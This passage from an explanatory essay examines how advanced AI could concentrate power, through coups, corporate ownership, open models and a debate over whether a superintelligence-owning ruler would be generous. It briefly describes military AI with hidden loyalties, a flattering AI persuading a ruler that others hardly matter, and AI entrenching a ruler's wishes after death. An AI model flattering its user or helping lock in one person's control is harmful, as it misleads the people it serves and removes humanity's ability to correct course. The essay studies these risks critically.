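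This kind of coup would require armed forces that depended heavily on AI, and no country has them yet. Plotters might also hesitate if they weren't sure the AI would obey them. Governments could reduce the danger by training military AI to follow the law and letting outside auditors check it for hidden loyalties.

### Voters, competitors and customers

All three arguments assume that the income or power from AI stays with a few people. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper, accepts that a few companies may receive most of the gains, but notes that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. Voters could tax the income, as Norwegians did with oil. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for today's established democracies,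 though oil never made Norway's workers unnecessary, as AI might.

Voters would also have to keep control for a long time. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that a later government could withhold shared wealth. It suggests giving people something they could withhold in return, as workers can now withhold their labour.

Competition could spread the gains from AI without any tax. Some economists fear that AI is a natural monopoly, a market that tends toward one supplier, because training a model is expensive but using it to answer a question is cheap, and because a company with more users gets more data to improve its models. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib 2026) argues that a large stock of data matters less now that companies compete mainly to build better virtual environments in which models learn by doing. It adds that the industry is very innovative despite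 having few companies. But even if five companies compete fiercely on price, a few dozen people can still control the technology.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may do more to spread control. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that they were about a year behind the best closed models in 2024 and about three months behind in late 2025. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds that the gap is still small. Kimi K3, a Chinese open model released in July 2026, matched the leading models but had no clear cost advantage. Many customers still pay several times more for closed models, partly because switching is costly and some want a supplier they can hold accountable. Open models therefore limit the leading companies' profits but do not eliminate those profits.

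If open models eliminated those profits, governments would have less to tax. Suppose an AI service costs $10 to run and sells for $50. The government can tax the company's $40 profit. If open models push the price down to $11, customers save $39, but the company makes only $1. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) describes this as a choice between cheap AI and public revenue. Cheap AI would save people money, but it would not restore their wages. A free model could also help a dictator with little money replace his clerks.

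Another objection is that AI companies need customers, and customers need incomes. Drago and Laine answer that companies could sell energy, land and computing to each other, to governments and to a few very rich people. The historical cases support their answer. Leopold sold rubber to Europeans and Obiang sold oil to foreigners, so neither needed local customers.

Owners also need courts and governments to protect their property. Ben Ali's relatives lost about 400 businesses when he fell, and the owner of a data centre could lose it just as quickly. This gives a government power over AI companies, but that power protects the public only if the government still answers to the public. If the government takes over the AI, it controls the income from the AI as well as the army.

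### Who controls frontier AI now

Most of the companies with the strongest AI are American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Elon Musk controls xAI, and Google's two founders hold a majority of the votes in its parent company. The main Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Alibaba. The advanced chips that run these systems are concentrated in a few rich countries. Chinese models led the download charts for open-weight AI by early 2026, according to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*. One venture investor estimated that about four in five of the start-ups it saw using open models had built on a Chinese one.

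Control is therefore far more concentrated than for most technologies, but no single company or government has all of it. The companies compete with one another and must obey the governments where they operate.

Access to the strongest capabilities has become less equal. Companies use some models internally without releasing them, and restrict others because their abilities could also help criminals. The computer scientist Boaz Barak worries in *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026) that restrictions on closed models and the rising cost of the largest systems could concentrate power, though he thinks people and legislators can still choose otherwise. Konwinski objects in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) that a company controlling access may start to see itself as the technology's governor, however good its intentions.

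Preventing misuse of AI conflicts with preventing concentration of power. A model that can help defend a hospital's computers may also help someone attack them. Drago and Laine think that locking down AI for safety is the most likely way to bring about the intelligence curse, and would rather invest in technical defences. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democracies and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. Neither approach helps much if a dangerous model arrives before the defences are ready.

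### What the companies have promised

OpenAI's 2018 charter commits the company to using its influence over advanced AI for everyone's benefit and to avoiding undue concentration of power. The company also capped what its investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and any profit beyond the caps would go to the non-profit that controlled the company.

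OpenAI removed the caps when it reorganised in October 2025. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the power to appoint the company's directors. If the company became enormously profitable, the foundation would receive roughly its share of the profits, while under the old rules it would have received everything above the caps. The foundation has said it will spend $25 billion, initially on health and on making society more resilient to AI. The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained commitments on safety and on the foundation's control, which they can try to enforce, but the commitments don't guarantee the public a particular sum.

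Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. A trust whose members own no shares in the company can appoint a majority of its board, although Anthropic says a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that he and the other co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. That could be a very large sum, but they would decide who receives it.

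Both companies are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance profits against a stated public purpose. In Delaware, where both are incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty, so losing a job to AI doesn't give a worker the right to sue.

Some proposals would give people a firmer claim than a promise. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested taxing large companies and private land at 2.5% of their value each year. He estimated that every American adult could receive about $13,500 a year within a decade. Congress has not adopted the plan, and it would leave out everyone outside the United States. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) instead proposes encouraging people around the world to buy shares in the companies that develop advanced AI. Shareholders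 would have legal rights that people relying on a promise lack, but people too poor to invest would need someone to give them shares.

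## Whether secure and wealthy rulers of AI would be generous

A ruler who didn't need workers, soldiers or taxpayers would lose his selfish reason to look after them. He would also lose some of the reasons past rulers had for mistreating people, and making everyone comfortable might cost him almost nothing. In 2026 Seth Herd, who writes about AI safety, and a writer with the pen name cousin_it debated what such a ruler would do. They revised their statements about ten times over a month in response to each other, and still disagreed when they published them.

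Both would prefer that nobody build superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people), or that it follow human morality instead of one person's orders. They are debating what would happen if people built one that simply obeyed its owner.

### Why Herd is optimistic

Herd thinks that most people are basically good, meaning they wish others more good than harm, and that their circumstances largely determine how they act. He blames most of the suffering under past rulers on greed, fear and bad information.

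Herd's example of greed is serfdom in imperial Russia. Landowners could have demanded less work and rent from their serfs, but the landowners would have become poorer, and some of the worst abuses happened when nobles faced financial ruin. Herd concludes that landowners cared little about serfs but rarely wanted them to suffer. He says he learned about the period entirely by asking AI models, so the example illustrates his argument more than it supports it.

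Fear made rulers worse because many of them risked death or torture if they lost power. Bad information also did damage. The party chief of one Soviet region promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, then had so many animals slaughtered that he crippled production for years. Herd expects superintelligent AI to give its owner great wealth, complete security and honest advice, which would remove these problems.

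Even slight goodwill might then be enough. Under Herd's argument, a ruler helps people if

weight he gives to their welfare × benefit to them > cost to him.

Suppose a landowner values a dollar for his serfs as much as ten cents for himself. Cutting their rent by $100 would cost him $100 but be worth only $10 to him, so he doesn't do it. If AI let him give them $100 worth of goods for $1, he would. But a ruler who didn't care about other people at all would not help them however little it cost, and one who hated them might spend money to hurt them.

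Herd also expects a secure ruler to become kinder over decades or centuries of talking with an honest AI and hearing from critics ("secure power probably purifies"). He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90% to 99% if one powerful person gains control of superintelligent AI and keeps it. He counts a future as good even if the ruler keeps a large share of the world's resources for his own projects. For the people most likely to gain control, he puts the chance of a truly horrible outcome at 1% to 10%. He stresses that he is very uncertain about these estimates and has found almost no careful analysis of the question.

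### Objections to Herd's argument

cousin_it thinks that rulers usually treated people worse when they had more power over them, and cites Leopold's treatment of Belgians and Congolese. An AI ruler would not need forced labour, but the early United States didn't need Native Americans' labour either, and it took their land. Herd replies that Americans wanted the land, whereas his ruler would have more resources than he could use. For cousin_it this is no guarantee, because the ruler might spend those resources on a few favourites or on new creatures that he liked better than people.

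A ruler who meant well could still force his religion or ideology on everyone. He might also not want honest advice. cousin_it says rulers have always preferred people who agree with them, and points to the US government's demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict what it does. A flattering AI could gradually convince a ruler that he was a great man and that other people hardly mattered.

Herd answers that the ruler would have to ask for flattery and would remember asking. But he concedes that people tend to avoid anyone who raises uncomfortable questions, and that a ruler might tell his AI to stop raising them. Honest advice helps only if the ruler listens. Mao, for example, purged the minister who criticised the Great Leap Forward.

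One reader of the debate objected that comfort makes people complacent. People often examine their values because something in their lives has gone wrong, and a ruler with every possible distraction might never need to. The reader compared him to a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for and faces difficulties only when he requests them. Nothing would correct the child's whims, so there is little reason to expect him to grow into a good adult.

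The same reader pointed out that the ruler might ask the AI to change him in some other way first. Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance that he asks for help in becoming a better person, and a 2% chance that he asks the AI to make his present beliefs permanent. Whichever comes first settles the matter, so the chance that he ever improves is

2 / (2 + 2) = 50%,

however many centuries he has. Herd's argument from long reflection therefore depends on the ruler not doing anything irreversible in the meantime.

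Another reader noted that many people are already safe and comfortable but still worry about what others think of them, so a ruler might reshape culture to make people admire him. Herd accepts this, but thinks the simplest way to win people's good opinion is to treat them well.

### What kind of person would end up in charge

Even if most people are basically good, the ruler might not be a typical person. 80,000 Hours warns that people willing to seize power are likely to have other bad traits. Herd thinks malevolent people make up less than 1% of humanity, but accepts that they hold more than their share of powerful positions. Suppose 1% of people are malevolent, and they are ten times as likely as others to gain control of the AI. The chance that the ruler is malevolent is then

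(10 × 1) / (10 × 1 + 99) ≈ 9%.

Nai and Toros looked for such a difference among politicians in *The peculiar personality of strongmen* (2020). They asked more than 1,800 scholars to rate 157 candidates who had run in 81 elections between 2016 and 2019. They then compared 14 successful right-wing politicians whom observers often call autocratic, including Vladimir Putin, Viktor Orbán and Donald Trump, with the rest. The table shows average scores on a scale from 0 to 4.

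| Trait | The 14 strongmen | Other right-wing candidates | All other candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy (callousness and lack of remorse) | 3.05 | 2.55 | 2.15 |
| Narcissism | 3.39 | 2.99 | 2.77 |
| Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people) | 2.83 | 2.45 | 2.18 |

The strongmen also scored lower on agreeableness and emotional stability. The gap shrinks by a third or more when the comparison includes only right-wing politicians, so part of it comes from differences between the right and the left.

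The scholars had not examined these men and could judge them only by their public behaviour. If a leader threatens journalists, a scholar will probably rate him as callous, and observers have reason to call him autocratic for the same threats. The ratings may therefore partly measure autocratic behaviour rather than the personality behind it. Only about six scholars rated each candidate, with two questions per trait, and the raters leaned slightly to the left on average.

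All 14 men also ran in competitive elections, so the study leaves out rulers who inherited power or rose through a ruling party, as in North Korea and China. Someone might gain control of AI by founding a company or by foreseeing how the technology would develop, and these routes may reward different traits. 80,000 Hours notes that he might even take power reluctantly, to stop others from racing to build unsafe AI, but does not find this very convincing. The study gives some reason to expect a worse than average ruler, but we can't tell from it how much worse.

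### Whether power makes people more selfish

Powerful people may be selfish because power changed them or because selfish people seek power. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues separated these explanations by giving people power at random. Their first experiment involved 478 business students in Switzerland. The 162 who became leaders decided how much money they and their followers would receive.

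Each leader had either one follower or three. He could keep a default split, give up 10 points so that a follower gained 20, or take 50 extra points while his followers lost a total of 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, which gave them 150 points and took 180 from their followers. The table shows the estimated share of leaders who took extra money at their followers' expense.

| | Three options | Four options |
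|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

Leaders with more power took more, but they may not have become worse people. The fourth option was more tempting because it offered three times as much money. When the leader took 50 points, a single follower lost 60, but three followers lost only 20 each, so a leader with three followers may have felt that he was hurting nobody very much.

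The second experiment tested whether leaders would break a rule they had endorsed. Before anyone knew who would lead, the students said what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% chose the option that took money from followers. The 168 leaders then made fifteen decisions. Partway through, 72 of them received two extra followers and, later, the more lucrative option.

Among leaders who had rejected taking the money, 47% of those with little power never took it in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those with more power. Some of this gap may be due to chance, because the leaders given more power already took more before they received it. But they went on to take still more, while the others hardly changed. Leaders who scored higher on honesty took less at the start, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. The effect was stronger in leaders with more testosterone.

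Mead (2018) suggests that power may make some people feel more entitled, which could explain why they exploit others. *Does power corrupt the mind?*, an article from the Shanghai business school CEIBS, reports that earlier studies found that people with more power relied less on moral rules when breaking the rules would benefit them.

The experiments were very different from ruling a country. The leaders were students, the decisions took minutes, and the average leader in the second experiment earned about $59. But as in the situation Herd describes, nobody could punish the leaders, and they knew exactly what each choice would do to their followers. Many still took the money, which suggests that security and good information aren't enough to make people generous.

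These leaders, unlike Herd's ruler, could gain only at their followers' expense. Herd's argument therefore depends heavily on abundance, and on whether people become generous when they have more money than they could ever spend.

### How much billionaires give away

Billionaires are probably the closest thing to a test of this. Those who sign the Giving Pledge, which began in 2010, publicly promise to give at least half their wealth to charity, during their lives or in their wills. *The Giving Pledge at 15* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2025) examines what became of the first year's 57 American signatories, counting each couple or family as one.

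Only one living couple, John and Laura Arnold, had given away half of their wealth. InvestmentNews' *Gates and Buffett's Giving Pledge is 15 years old* puts their gifts at about $4.76 billion and their remaining wealth at $2.93 billion, which means they had given away about 62%. Eight signatories who had since died also kept the promise, including Chuck Feeney, who gave away his entire $8 billion.

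These 57 signers of the Giving Pledge have given an estimated $201 billion in total, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. *Giving Pledge at 15*, a report from the Institute for Policy Studies, found that 32 of them were alive and still billionaires, and that their wealth had grown by 283% since they signed. That is about 9% a year over fifteen years, even after their gifts. To fulfil their pledges today, those 32 would have to give another $370 billion.

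This makes the signatories look less generous than they may turn out to be. Those still alive can leave the money to charity in their wills, and a count of current billionaires leaves out anyone who gave away enough to stop being one. eJewishPhilanthropy describes the institute as generally critical of the policies that made such fortunes possible, so the institute may have preferred a harsh measure. Some people outside the pledge have also given a great deal. Fortune (2026) cites Forbes estimates that George Soros, who never signed, has given away 76% of his wealth, compared with 30% for Warren Buffett.

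Herd's argument requires rulers to give much less than half, though. If AI made the world economy 100 times larger and the AI's ruler gave away 1% of the output, everyone else would share as much as the whole world produces now, or roughly $14,000 a year each. Most of the signatories have probably given well over 1% of their fortunes, so their record supports Herd's view that very rich people rarely give nothing. It gives less support to the idea that they will share most of what they can't use.

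Society also rewards billionaires for giving, with tax relief and praise, and a ruler who controlled everything would need neither. According to Fortune (2025), most of the signatories' gifts went to private foundations and to funds that let donors choose the charities later, so a donor can give away a great deal and still decide who benefits.

### Whether spreading AI would be safer

Herd also claims that giving superintelligent AI to many people would be more dangerous than leaving it with one. He thinks wide access to today's open models probably makes the world safer, but he worries about later systems that could invent new weapons or build even better AI. Owners might strike first for fear that someone else would, and a single vicious owner could cause a catastrophe. Preventing this might require watching every computer and workshop in the world, and whoever did the watching would have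 the concentrated power that spreading AI was supposed to avoid.

cousin_it replies that defences improve too. If someone designs a virus in a basement, other people's AI can design a cure, and police drones can shoot down an assassin's drone. Larger attacks would be easier for governments with more powerful AI to detect. Ordinary people would mostly use their AI to look after themselves and resist oppression. This is plausible for many weapons, but a reader objected that it bets on defence winning against every weapon anyone ever invents. cousin_it accepts that there could be exceptions, but considers the danger from rulers more certain.

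Much of the disagreement is about whether one bad person could cause a disaster alone. Suppose each person with control has a 5% chance of being malevolent, independently of the others.

| People with control | Chance of disaster if any one of them can cause it | Chance of disaster if it takes more than half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 64% | almost zero |

Sharing control over an AI is very different from giving everyone a copy. Twenty people who share one AI, and need a majority to give it orders, are in the right-hand column, but if they each owned a dangerous AI and nobody could defend against them, they would be in the middle column. Herd thinks a small cooperative group would be safer than a single ruler, and would prefer the group to answer to the public. But the low figures hold only if the group keeps sharing power, and Mao and Xi both removed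 colleagues who could have restrained them.

### Harm, neglect and comfort without a say

Herd's argument is strongest against the fear that a ruler would deliberately harm people for gain. Leopold brutalised villagers to get rubber, which AI and robots could make without them. 80,000 Hours adds that a ruler who was certain to stay in power would have no rational need to torture dissidents or censor critics. But spite and fanaticism don't depend on scarcity. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people between 1975 and 1979 while trying to remake society, and greed explains little of the killing. The historical record shows that such rulers exist, but we can't use it to estimate how likely one would be to control AI.

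A ruler can neglect people simply by being indifferent to them. Obiang's government did little for health although it could easily have afforded to do more, but no past ruler could help everyone at almost no cost to himself. Neglect might do more damage in an automated economy, because people whose work had lost its value might be unable to support themselves.

People could also live comfortably without any say in government, as many Gulf citizens do. But Gulf rulers still have to fear revolt, and no historical case shows whether a ruler safe from it would keep paying citizens for generations.

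Even people who lived comfortably under such rulers would lose their political say, which 80,000 Hours argues is valuable in itself. It also asks readers to imagine the moral blind spots of the Romans or Victorians becoming permanent. Herd lists this kind of mistake as a risk and gives the example of a ruler who never recognises that some AI systems can suffer.

Successors have often reversed a ruler's mistakes, as in China after Mao and Mozambique after Machel. An AI that kept enforcing the ruler's wishes after his death could prevent this.
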